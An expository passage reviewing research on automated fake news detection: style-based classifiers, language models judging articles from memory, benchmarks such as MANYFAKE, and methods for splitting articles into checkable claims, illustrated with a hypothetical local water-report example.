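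Any detector that works from word counts must give a text the same score after two of its phrases are swapped. Such a detector counts how often each word in its vocabulary occurs and computes the score from those counts alone. In the water report, "The highest reading was below the legal limit" would be true, and "The legal limit was below the highest reading" would be false. Both sentences contain the same words the same number of times, so the score is the same whatever weights the detector has learned and however much data it was trained on.

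Counting pairs of neighbouring words would distinguish the two sentences. It would not show which of them is true.

The Fakebox tests consist of a few examples, with no count of how often each alteration succeeded, and Fakebox was not a good detector to begin with. In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) ran a more systematic test on BERT, a language model that does take word order into account. They fine-tuned it on news articles from the 2016 US election until it reached 98.8% accuracy. They then used a script to negate sentences throughout the test articles, changing "is" to "is not" or "is not" to "is" wherever the script recognised a suitable verb.

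The detector changed its label for 0.3% of the articles, and the probability it gave for an article being fake moved by 0.0001 on average. Dilution cannot explain this, because the script altered sentences throughout the text. In the formula, k was large and the separation was still about zero, so δ must have been about zero too. The script was crude and did not always produce a proper negation, but if the detector's output depended on what the articles asserted, we would still expect some visible effect.

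Flores and Hao also replaced Democratic politicians with random Republicans, and vice versa, in true texts where this created a falsehood. The detector changed its label in 4% of cases. A second detector, trained on short statements by politicians, changed 15.5% of its labels after negation and 20% after the name swap. But it was only 57.5% accurate on unaltered texts, so many of these changes may have been arbitrary.

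### Training on partly true articles

One could reply that most of these detectors were not trained on partly true misinformation. A detector trained on wholly fabricated stories will learn what those stories look like. Schuster and colleagues did train their detector on inverted statements, and it still failed. But inverting a statement is an artificial way to create a falsehood, and more realistic examples might teach a detector more.

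Huang and McKeown set out to provide such examples after finding that mixed articles usually contain only one or two false claims. They started from real reports by outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Software identified the sentence that mattered most to each story, and a language model replaced it with a plausible alternative that fitted the surrounding text. An entailment check discarded replacements that followed from the original sentence, since those would still be true. They also added propaganda to some of the articles, either emotive wording or an invented quotation from an authority. Finally, crowd workers looked for evidence on each new sentence, and the researchers kept only those the workers judged inaccurate. The dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them real.

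The researchers trained detectors on PropaNews and tested them on human-written articles that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on the output of three earlier generators, Grover, FactGen and FakeEvent, which write entire false articles. They also made one-sentence versions, in which each generator replaced only the key sentence of a real article. The table gives the AUC in percent for a detector based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Random scoring would give 50.

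| Training articles | PolitiFact test | Snopes test |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, whole articles | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| Grover, one sentence | 49.7 | 44.4 |
| FakeEvent, one sentence | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| FactGen, one sentence | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| PropaNews without the propaganda | 61.8 | 52.8 |
| PropaNews | 65.3 | 53.0 |

Training on PropaNews improved detection on the PolitiFact articles by almost eight points over the best earlier training data. But the detector would still rate a real article as more suspicious than a fake one about a third of the time, which is too often to be useful. On the Snopes articles, it was barely better than chance. Propaganda is a matter of style rather than fact, and nearly half of the PolitiFact gain disappears without it in the training data.

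Detectors trained on the one-sentence versions of the rival methods did no better than chance, even though those versions have the right proportion of truth to falsehood. Huang and McKeown suggest that Grover and FactGen write from left to right without seeing what comes after the gap, so the new sentence often clashes with the next one. A detector trained on such articles can learn to detect this clash, which a competent human writer would not leave.

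PropaNews may have a milder form of the same flaw. Each of its false articles contains a machine-written sentence and its real articles contain none, so a detector could tell them apart by signs of machine writing instead of by whether they are true. Even with that possible help, four detectors were only 50.6% to 69.8% accurate on PropaNews's own test articles.

More data did not solve the problem. The researchers enlarged the training set up to ten times with articles that crowd workers had not checked. Performance rose at first, then levelled off at five times the original size. They conclude that their articles still differ from human-written fake news in style, intent and kind of falsehood.

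An analysis of the detector's mistakes suggests a limit that no training set of this kind could remove. Recognising about 30% of the missed articles as fake required stable background knowledge. One claimed that US law required immigration authorities to fill 34,000 detention beds every day, when it only required them to have that many available. Another 48% required knowledge of recent events, and the rest required comparing several documents. The detector recognised 69% of fake articles published before 2019, when RoBERTa's training text ends, but only 52% of later ones. That gap should have been much smaller if style were enough to identify fake news.

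### Attempts since 2025

Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, tried the training remedy again with a newer language model. They extracted the main facts from real vaccination articles, had the model change some of those facts and rewrite the articles to match, and added the 338 rewritten articles to an existing collection of real and fake news.

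A detector built to look for factual inconsistencies improved steadily as the share of altered articles in its training data grew, from an F1 of 0.53 with none to 0.70 with 90%, but the test set also contained altered articles. On ordinary fake news alone, training with the altered articles lowered the F1 of standard detectors by 7.1% on average, because the detectors had learned to recognise this particular kind of synthetic article. BERT's F1 rose by about one point when altered articles made up 10% of its training data, then dropped from 0.78 to 0.43 when they made up 30%.

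This is an imperfect test of the idea because the model often altered the articles poorly. One altered article said both that marijuana can harm developing brains and that it improves young people's thinking, and it still ended with PolitiFact's "Pants on Fire" rating. A detector could do well on such articles by finding contradictions that a careful writer would avoid.

Most other recent work tries to stop detectors from relying on style. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this reliance. They had a language model rewrite texts so that, for instance, one tone (formal or informal) went with misinformation in the training data and with real news in the test data. Across 16 datasets, five trained detectors averaged between 77% and 80% accuracy under normal conditions. With the tone reversed, they averaged between 7% and 15%.

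Scores that far below chance show that the detectors had learned the tone and little else. After training on texts in which sentiment gave the answer away, one detector even became better at telling positive from negative reviews and posts. Paraphrasing all the texts before training and testing, to remove the misleading tone, brought average accuracy back up to between 53% and 63%. (Language models that judge a text directly depend less on such cues, but Wang and colleagues found that explicit reasoning helped them mainly when the core claim was entirely false.)

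Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, found a similar dependence on emotion. In one test, rewriting articles in a neutral tone lowered a detector's average F1 from 72.7 to 59.3, although the central claims mostly stayed the same. They developed AdSent, a detector that depends less on sentiment. *FactGuard* (2025) instead bases its judgment on the events an article describes and, to a lesser extent, on common sense. That could expose an implausible event, but a lead reading above the legal limit is no less plausible than one below it.

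The most thorough attempt, *MANTIS* (2026), uses a language model to rewrite each training article in six ways: as mainstream news, as tabloid copy, with neutral emotion, with stronger emotion, as public information, and as a bid for attention. The facts are supposed to stay the same, and human annotators confirmed that they did in 58 of 60 sampled cases. At each training step, the detector learns from the original article and whichever of the six versions it currently classifies least accurately, so it cannot do well by relying on any one of these features.

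The main measure is how often at least one of three rewrites makes the detector misclassify an article it had classified correctly. On celebrity news, this rate was 5.1% for *MANTIS* and 8.6% for an earlier method called SheepDog. On political news, it was 7.5% for *MANTIS* and 8.6% for AdSent, a difference of about one article, since the test set has only 90. The detector's accuracy on the original political articles was almost 94%.

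This helps protect against fabricated stories written as sober reporting, but partly true misinformation poses the opposite problem. *MANTIS* trains a detector to give the same answer when only the wording changes, whereas the water report requires a different answer when one fact changes and the wording hardly does. A detector could ignore rewording perfectly by looking only at an article's subject, but it would then miss every change like the one in the water report. Training a detector to ignore wording might even make it less likely to notice that "below" has become "above", although the paper does not test this.

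A different approach is to mark text as it is written so that later edits can be detected. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) uses a watermark, a hidden pattern in a language model's choice of words, which edits disrupt. To test the method, the researchers had another model turn watermarked texts into misinformation by changing at most six words in each. People who read 50 of the altered texts agreed that 90% contained clear misinformation. The software detected the edit in 81% of texts with one changed token (a word or part of a word) and in about 91% of those with two or more.

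This method detects such small changes far better than style-based detectors do, and it can also locate the edit. But it works only if a model with the right watermark wrote the original text, so it cannot help with a report that a journalist wrote. It also cannot detect a falsehood that was there from the start, and correcting a mistake disrupts the watermark pattern as much as introducing one.

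## What happens when a language model judges the whole article

Unlike a style-based detector, a large language model has learned many facts about the world, so it can sometimes recognise a false sentence that reads exactly like a true one. Without a web search, it can judge the article only by what it learned from its training text, whether the article contradicts itself, and how plausible the story is.

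### Memory, consistency and plausibility

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, tested whether language models could detect very small factual changes from memory. They had a model change one keyword in each of 26,803 factual sentences, for example making a Scottish musician Irish. They then asked the same model whether each sentence contained misinformation. GPT-4 Turbo caught 23% of the altered sentences when it answered immediately and 58% when it first reasoned step by step. The published precision implies that reasoning also raised its false alarm rate from about 4% to 10%.

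Success depended heavily on the subject. With reasoning, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the changes in sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those in sentences about people and entertainment. It also did better when the subjects had popular Wikipedia pages.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that a model's verdict can depend on recognising the names in a claim. They had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 fact-checked claims without any evidence, first as written and then with the names hidden. Hiding the names reduced the share of true claims it accepted from 42% to 13%. For example, it judged the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine certainly true, but certainly false when placeholders replaced "Russia" and "COVID-19".

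Hiding the names removes much of what a claim asserts, so some drop is reasonable. But the same measure rose for a model whose training ended before the events, which suggests that Qwen had been recalling how the stories turned out. Qwen's overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points, because it called more claims false and most of them were false.

A model can't check the water report from memory, because the inspectors' reading of 4 micrograms may be only on the council's website, or the test may have taken place after the model's training ended. A model also can't reliably tell where its memory stops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoff dates, and that the date its developer declares can be wrong by months or years. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

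Checking for contradictions doesn't help either. A reading above the limit fits everything else in the report, including the lead pipes and the plan to replace them. A contradiction would appear only if the writer had carelessly left the true reading somewhere else in the text. (Numbers cause trouble even for models that have evidence to compare them with, according to *NumPert* (2025).)

That leaves plausibility, from which a model can estimate only a general rate of error. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 towns fail a test for lead in their drinking water and the local newspapers report all 50 failures correctly, but ten other newspapers each wrongly report a failure in a town that passed. If the 60 articles are otherwise alike, even a model given these numbers would have to assign each one the same one-in-six chance of being false, so it could only flag all of them or none. Flagging them all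 would mean rejecting five accurate warnings about contaminated water for every false one.

Relying on plausibility can also make a model reject true news. An editor at *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened and that the confusion might have come from sensational headlines or misinformation, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Two days after the capture, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

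### The MANYFAKE test

The most detailed test of language models on partly true articles is MANYFAKE, a dataset that Wang and colleagues released with *Many Ways to Be Fake* in April 2026. Its 6,798 articles are typically about 450 words long and cover eight subjects, including politics, public health and local news. Language models wrote all of them, mostly starting from claims that Snopes had rated true or false. The articles are split evenly into six categories, and all of them count as fake.

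The table shows the share of each category that three models labelled fake. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a medium amount of reasoning before answering.

| Category | How the article departs from the truth | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | invents an event on a given subject | 10% | 67% | 92% |
| False statement expansion | builds a story on a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
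| Style imitation | invents a story in the manner of a real article | 12% | 64% | 75% |
| Contextual fabrication | surrounds a claim with invented background | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| Fact mismatch | combines a true claim with facts from another story | 2% | 47% | 66% |
| Minor misrepresentation | changes small factual details | 2% | 52% | 66% |

These figures cover the half of the dataset that a model revised in up to three rounds. For the other half, a model produced three revisions of each article and chose the most convincing one. The results there were similar, though Gemini caught only 61% of the minor misrepresentations.

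GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did worst on the three categories that mix truth with falsehood, and Gemini did worst on two of them. Smaller models did badly on every category but showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, caught 33% of the stories built on a false statement and 6% of the minor misrepresentations.

Memory probably explains part of this. Directly prompted stories and stories built on a false statement are both wholly fabricated, yet all three models in the table were better at detecting the latter, GPT-5.1 by 20 percentage points. The false statements came from Snopes, so the models' training data may well have included debunkings of them, but it would have nothing on events that a model had just invented for a directly prompted story. One article built on a false statement has the comedians the Three Stooges performing at half-time in the first Super Bowl, which a model can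 reject if it has learned who did perform.

The partly true articles also start from claims on Snopes, and a model may have learned the original facts well enough in training to detect a change. It would not have that advantage with the water report, so Gemini's 66% is probably too high for recent local news.

### Whether reasoning helps

The MANYFAKE results don't really support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helped mainly with obvious fabrications. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when it used medium reasoning instead of little or none.

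| Category | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | −6 | +10 |
| False statement expansion | +1 | +3 |
| Style imitation | +2 | +8 |
| Contextual fabrication | −3 | +12 |
| Fact mismatch | −3 | +8 |
| Minor misrepresentation | +3 | +11 |

Reasoning raised Gemini's score slightly more on minor misrepresentations than on directly prompted stories. It raised the score least on stories built on a false statement, where there was little room to improve. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.1's score in three categories. GPT-5.1's largest gain was on minor misrepresentations, the opposite of what the paper's conclusion would lead us to expect.

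The Gemini figures can be read more favorably to the paper, since reasoning cut the model's misses by 53% for directly prompted stories but by only 24% for minor misrepresentations. Many subtle cases did remain difficult, but it isn't fair to say that reasoning did little for them.

### The missing false alarm rate

All these percentages are recall. MANYFAKE contains no accurate articles, and the paper's appendix adds none, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from it. A program that called every article fake would score 100% in every category, and one that labeled articles at random, with even odds, would match GPT-5.1 on minor misrepresentations.

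GPT-4o seldom labeled any article "fake". It caught only 1.6% of the minor misrepresentations, but it also labeled as real 90% of the directly prompted stories and 71% of those built on a false statement. Its low detection rate for minor misrepresentations therefore may not reflect a specific problem with partly true articles, and the test provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o found them more suspicious than accurate ones.

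The wording of the question may have contributed. The models had to answer 0 or 1 according to whether the article was more likely to be fake news, with no explanation and no option to answer "unsure". A reader could reasonably decide that a report with a single altered detail isn't fake news. A model that detected the error but classified the article this way would be counted as having missed it.

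The form of the answer can affect how many fake articles a model misses. In *Disinformation Detection*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether an article contained any misleading information, and told it to examine the article's people, places, dates and events one step at a time. When GPT-4 answered yes or no, it missed 13% of the fake articles that a chatbot had merely polished and 18% of those that merged a fake article with a real one. When it gave a score from 1 to 100, it missed 5% and 12%. However, Jiang and colleagues report only the fake articles that GPT-4 missed, so scoring may also have led it to flag more real articles as fake.

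*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* provides some of the missing figures for recent models. It tested four models without web search on 1,800 real articles, 1,421 of them celebrity gossip and 379 hard news.

| Model | Real gossip articles called fake | Real hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
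| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |

If Gemini behaved similarly on MANYFAKE, its high recall reflects an ability to tell true from false. GPT-5.2 is a later model than GPT-5.1, but its results suggest that some of GPT-5.1's recall could come from a general tendency to label articles false.

The difference would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 articles contain a minor misrepresentation. A detector with 66% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 13 of the 20, along with ten accurate articles. A detector with 52% recall and a 12% false alarm rate would flag ten of the 20 and about 118 accurate articles, so an editor who might tolerate the first detector would soon stop using the second.

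The figures from the two datasets aren't fully comparable. The real articles cover events such as Prince Harry's wedding in 2018, which are probably in a model's training data, so false alarms may be more common on recent news. The real articles are also human-written, whereas MANYFAKE is entirely machine-written. When DeepSeek rewrote 50 real gossip articles in a more sober style, GPT-5.2 labelled 16 of them fake, up from 11, and Gemini labelled one fake, up from none. A proper comparison would need accurate articles about the same events as the MANYFAKE stories, written by the same models.

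Single verdicts can also be unstable. DeepSeek wrongly labelled 249 of the gossip articles fake, but when the researcher asked the same question again with the randomness setting at zero, it labelled 94 of them real.

### What the test articles contain

Some MANYFAKE articles may also contain no clear falsehood. Wang and colleagues label an article fake because of how a model produced it, without checking every claim. Two researchers read a sample of 480 first drafts, 80 from each category, and flagged 49. In 14, the model had refused the task or pointed out that the story was fictional, and in 17 it had corrected the false statement. The researchers could not establish whether the other 18 were true or false.

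Software then removed articles with the first few problems from the whole dataset, but unverifiable articles stayed in. These 18 articles made up about 4% of the remaining sample, too few to change the results much if they were spread evenly across categories. Wang and colleagues do not report which categories they came from. In the worst case, all 18 were minor misrepresentations, more than a fifth of the 80 in the sample. Gemini's 66% could then correspond to about 85% of the articles with a verifiable error.

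The researchers also accepted drafts that were misleading rather than factually wrong, so some of the articles may be true but misleading. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into a more extreme version of this problem in *Beyond Belief*. They asked four older models for misleading stories and kept those that one of the four, GPT-4o-mini, rated credible and worth sharing. They audited 150 of the stories and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false.

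A model that expands a short claim into a full article will often invent names, quotations and background, so an article labeled a "minor misrepresentation" may contain many more falsehoods than the one its label refers to. The revisions also added invented authorities, such as nonexistent research groups, to about a quarter of all the articles, and invented background details to another quarter.

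Gemini detected articles with either kind of addition more easily than those with added true facts or an adjusted style. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.1. They suggest that fabricated authorities give a model more errors to find, while extra true statements make the story more plausible. These results fit the idea that accurate material protects a falsehood, but every article received one of the four revisions. Without an unrevised version for comparison, it is unclear whether the true facts made detection harder or the invented details made it easier.

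Gemini's summaries of its reasoning also suggest that it relied on such errors. When it was right, the most common reasons were factual inconsistencies and incorrect people or organisations. The water report has a real council, real inspectors and a real legal limit, so the reading would be a model's only evidence. MANYFAKE therefore probably makes partly true articles look easier to detect than a carefully altered local report would be.

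### Results from the Penn State competition

A smaller test used stories that people wrote with the help of chatbots for the fake news competition at Penn State. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge the 189 stories that had no pictures, from the text alone. The story counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| How the participant made the story | Stories | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
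|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded a false statement | 70 | 69% | 73% | 40% |
| Gave a simple instruction | 59 | 63% | 75% | 46% |
| Imitated existing articles | 40 | 50% | 58% | 30% |
| Distorted supplied facts | 17 | 47% | 65% | 29% |

GPT-4o and Llama did worst on the stories that distorted true facts, as one would expect from MANYFAKE, while Gemini did worst on imitations. But the samples were small. GPT-4o caught eight of the 17 distorted stories (47%), so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 69%. It caught 62% of the stories made by the other three methods, which is well within that range, so the difference may be due to chance.

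The results for later changes to a story come from even smaller groups. No model caught any of the stories to which participants had added real facts after the first draft, but there were only two or four of these. GPT-4o caught three of the 11 stories with extra examples and details, and Gemini caught seven. Stories that participants had revised by hand fooled most readers, but GPT-4o caught ten of the 13 and Gemini caught 11. Revising by hand may make a story more convincing to people without changing anything a model relies on.

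The gap between people and software is larger for local news. Human readers caught 16 of about 24 local stories, while Gemini caught 11, GPT-4o seven and Llama four. The readers belonged to the university and could draw on their knowledge of the area. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to the scarcity of local events in training data. GPT-5.1 was also comparatively weak on local news in MANYFAKE, although it and Gemini 3 Flash both did significantly worse on public health than on AI and technology.

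The competition also shows how much a model's recall depends on the test. GPT-4o caught 47% of the fact-distorting stories in the competition, but less than 2% of the comparable articles in MANYFAKE. The competition used a slightly earlier version of the model, asked it to explain its verdict, and used stories written by volunteers, whose inventions included scientists discovering what dinosaurs really sounded like. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and neither figure measures GPT-4o's general ability to detect partly true misinformation.

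### Newer models

No one appears to have published a test of models released in the second half of 2026 on partly true articles without web search. *Beyond Belief* includes Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is newer than any model in MANYFAKE, but tests it on short false notices about matters such as payments and schedules. It mainly examines whether the model acts on these notices, not whether it can find an error in a news report.

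Newer models would probably do better on MANYFAKE. Recall on minor misrepresentations rose from 1.6% with GPT-4o to 52% with a version of GPT-5.1 from a year later, though without a false alarm rate it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgment. A model with a larger memory would recognise more altered facts about well-documented people and events, and one that reasons better would notice more contradictions. But neither improvement would let a model check what the inspectors measured in March if the only record is on the council's website.

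## Splitting an article into claims that can be checked

Software with access to the council's website could find the error in the water report, but it first needs a specific claim to look up. Searching for the article's full text would mostly return pages about lead pipes, water tests and child health that agree with it. Most systems for checking long texts therefore begin by splitting the text into separate claims, a step called decomposition. Later steps use only these claims, so even a perfect checker will miss a falsehood that was lost in the split.

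### Three sentences, step by step

Suppose that the town is Harnby, that the test took place in March 2026, and that the newspaper's report includes this passage:

> Inspectors sampled 40 taps in March, two of them in the primary school, and the highest lead reading was above the legal limit of 10 micrograms per litre. Six streets still have lead pipes, and the council plans to replace them next year. This is a disgrace, because lead can harm young children's development.

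The software first selects the checkable statements. All three sentences contain some. The software drops "It is a disgrace" because it is an opinion, but keeps the rest of that sentence.

It then splits the compound sentences. The opening sentence contains four claims: inspectors sampled 40 taps, two of the taps were in the school, the legal limit is 10 micrograms, and the highest reading was above it.

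Most of these claims are too vague to look up without the rest of the article. "The council" could be any council, "them" could be anything, and "next year" depends on when the article appeared. The software has to replace such words with what they refer to, which researchers call decontextualisation. Some systems do this before splitting the sentences.

Checking takes time and money, so the last step is to rank the claims by how much they deserve it. This is one reasonable result:

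| Priority | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | The highest lead reading in Harnby's March 2026 water test was above the legal limit of 10 micrograms per litre. |
| 2 | The legal limit for lead in Harnby's drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre. |
| 3 | Six streets in Harnby had lead pipes in 2026. |
| 4 | Harnby council plans to replace the lead pipes in six streets in 2027. |
| 5 | Two of the taps that inspectors sampled in Harnby in March 2026 were in the primary school. |
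| 6 | Inspectors sampled 40 taps in Harnby in March 2026. |
| 7 | Lead can harm the development of young children. |

The false claim ranks first because the article's message depends on it, and the claim about children ranks last, though it is easy to check, because hardly anyone disputes it. In other articles, the falsehood may be in what looks like a minor detail, and a system that checks only the top few claims would miss it.

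### What each method changed

ClaimBuster, which Hassan and colleagues presented in 2017, scores sentences by how check-worthy they are so that fact-checkers can start with the most important ones. However, it does not split a sentence into separate claims.

Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *ContextClaim* that what counts as important varies between institutions, regions and cultures, and changes over time. They prefer to ask whether a claim can be checked at all. This is a safer filter for partly true misinformation because it keeps false details that look unimportant, though it leaves more claims to check.

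Deciding whether a sentence can be checked can require background knowledge. "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" looks like a statement about two real people unless the reader knows that they are cartoon characters. Li and colleagues' system looks up a sentence's names on Wikipedia and gives a summary to the software that decides whether the sentence can be checked. This improved results in most, but not all, of their setups.

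ClaimDecomp, by Chen and colleagues (2022), turns political claims from PolitiFact into yes-or-no questions about what each claim states and what it implies. For the water report, a literal question would be whether the highest reading was above the limit, and an implied one would be whether the water is unsafe to drink. But Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that the questions were based on journalists' finished fact-checks as well as on the claims. A system checking a new claim has no finished fact-check to work from.

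FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), splits biographies written by language models into much smaller pieces called "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Its score is the share of these facts that a source such as Wikipedia supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the same biographies received different scores with different splitting methods.

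Very small pieces can also be trivial. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" as an example of what FActScore's method can produce. Such statements are always true, so they make a partly true article look more accurate than it is. If a splitter turned the 19 correct claims in the water report into 57 and left the false one whole, the share of true claims would rise from 95% to 98%.

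Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, adds a check for ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't make clear which is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any unambiguous parts, so a false detail in those parts would go unchecked.

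In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted followed from the original text. They covered 88% of the checkable details, compared with 56% for VeriScore, an earlier method that also tries to extract only checkable claims. If Claimify misses false details as often as true ones, it would miss an article's only false detail about one time in eight. Results might differ for news articles, since they are written differently from chatbot answers.

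### Pieces that are too small

Suppose an article states that a mayor resigned because of an audit that the city published in May, but the real reason was illness. A splitter might return "The mayor resigned" and "The city published an audit in May". Both claims are true and neither includes the false reason for the resignation, so the sentence passes.

A split is safe only if each claim follows from the sentence and the sentence follows from the claims taken together. The mayor example meets the first condition but not the second, and Claimify's 99% figure measures only the first.

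Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found this error in practice in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. They examined the statement that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. The software split this into one claim about the visas and another about the deportations, and dropped the reason from both. Their remedy is to repeat the reason in each claim. Magomere and colleagues instead have the model list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and attribution, before splitting it.

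### Pieces that are too large

A checker can miss a false detail when it checks a large piece of text that is mostly true. Magomere and colleagues compared their splitter with DyDecomp, the method from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), which learns how finely to split a text for a particular checker. DyDecomp split long Bing Chat answers into fewer than two pieces on average, and the checker caught 8% of the answers that contained an unsupported claim. Their splitter produced about 31 claims per answer, and the checker caught 50%.

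The new splitter also caused more false alarms. The checker wrongly rejected 39% of the sound answers with the new splitter, compared with about 6% with DyDecomp. Much of the gain in recall therefore came from rejecting more answers, whether or not they were sound.

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues chose a middle course for *COMMUNITYFACT* (2026), a dataset of 15,992 claims taken from posts on X and from Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. They instructed the model that extracted the claims to merge closely related details about who, what, when and where, and warned it, "Do NOT hyper-fragment the text". Each claim must make sense to someone who has never seen the post, so the model should write "U.S. visas" rather than "visas" where the country matters. A second pass removes claims that are too fragmented.

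Under this rule, the two Harnby claims about sampling would probably become one: "Inspectors sampled 40 taps in Harnby in March 2026, two of them in the primary school." This saves a search and keeps all the information. But Singh and colleagues did not test whether the rule makes checking more accurate. They also wanted only a few important claims from each post, so their instructions would leave out most of the claims in a 20-claim article.

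### Claims that change on the way

A true claim can look false without its context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. A splitter extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". The checker then finds that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and marks the claim false.

To measure how often missing context changes a verdict, researchers checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the missing context added. With Google Search as the source, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extraction method, and Claimify had the lowest rate. Some of these changes may have come from the search itself, since two wordings of the same claim can bring up different pages.

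Readers can't easily tell whether a claim has enough context. Singh and colleagues' own reviewers judged 99.7% of the claims in a sample of the dataset to be self-contained, while crowd workers who did the same task judged 84% to be.

Names and numbers can also disappear, especially from news. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, measured how many of the names, dates and figures in a text survived the split. With the small model Qwen3-8B, more than 99% survived in Wikipedia sentences, but only 83% in news headlines and descriptions. Automatic repairs raised the news figure to 88%. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, they raised it from 84% to almost 100%. (The measure looks for matching words, so it may count some harmless rephrasing as a loss.)

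A more awkward error occurs when the splitter corrects a falsehood instead of extracting it. Hu and colleagues gave a model the false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The model returned four claims, each stating that one of the men had *not* founded one of the institutions. All four are true, so a checker would find nothing wrong. A model with better factual knowledge may be more prone to this error, and partly true misinformation contains plenty of factual claims for it to correct.

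Smaller changes can matter too. Singh and colleagues found that a claim in their dataset sometimes differed slightly in meaning from its source, for example when "the highest" became "among the highest".

Newer systems may make fewer serious mistakes. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 randomly chosen passages. Most were minor, and none of the splits omitted or invented information. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across the whole sample.

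### Whether splitting improves the verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting an article into smaller claims, which might be easier to check, improves the final verdict. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small fact-checking model of the same name, found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and had inconsistent effects on specialised checkers. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive. The paper recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

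Hu and colleagues tested the question more thoroughly, with three splitting methods, three checkers and four datasets. One dataset, WiCE, consists of Wikipedia sentences and is relevant here because a partly supported sentence counts as unsupported. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Guessing would score 50%.

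| Splitting method | Claims per sentence | AlignScore (weaker checker) | MiniCheck (stronger checker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| WiCE's own method | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Splitting helped the weaker checker slightly with two of the three methods but hurt the stronger checker with all three, mainly by causing more false alarms. The published figures imply that FActScore's method raised MiniCheck's recall for unsupported sentences from 87% to 89% and its false alarm rate from 27% to 47%.

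To explain this pattern, Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off. Let A(whole) be a checker's accuracy on the original text and A(part) its accuracy on the simpler claims. Retrieving evidence for the whole text goes wrong with probability e. Splitting it and retrieving evidence for every part goes wrong with probability E, which is larger. Splitting is worthwhile when

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

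As an invented example, suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 75% on parts would improve its overall accuracy from 57% to 64%, but a strong one that goes from 85% to 90% would drop from 81% to 77% overall. Hu and colleagues did not measure the two error rates separately, so the formula is a plausible but untested explanation.

They did test one prediction, that longer texts should benefit more from splitting. They combined between one and nine statements from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each combination into a fixed number of claims. For single statements, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For combinations of nine, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of statements, which again suggests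 that very fine splitting is a mistake.

Complete Bing Chat answers are the closest thing in the study to partly true articles. They are a few hundred words long, and one refuted claim makes an answer count as unsupported. Hu and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for these answers, and the recall and false alarm rates below follow from their figures.

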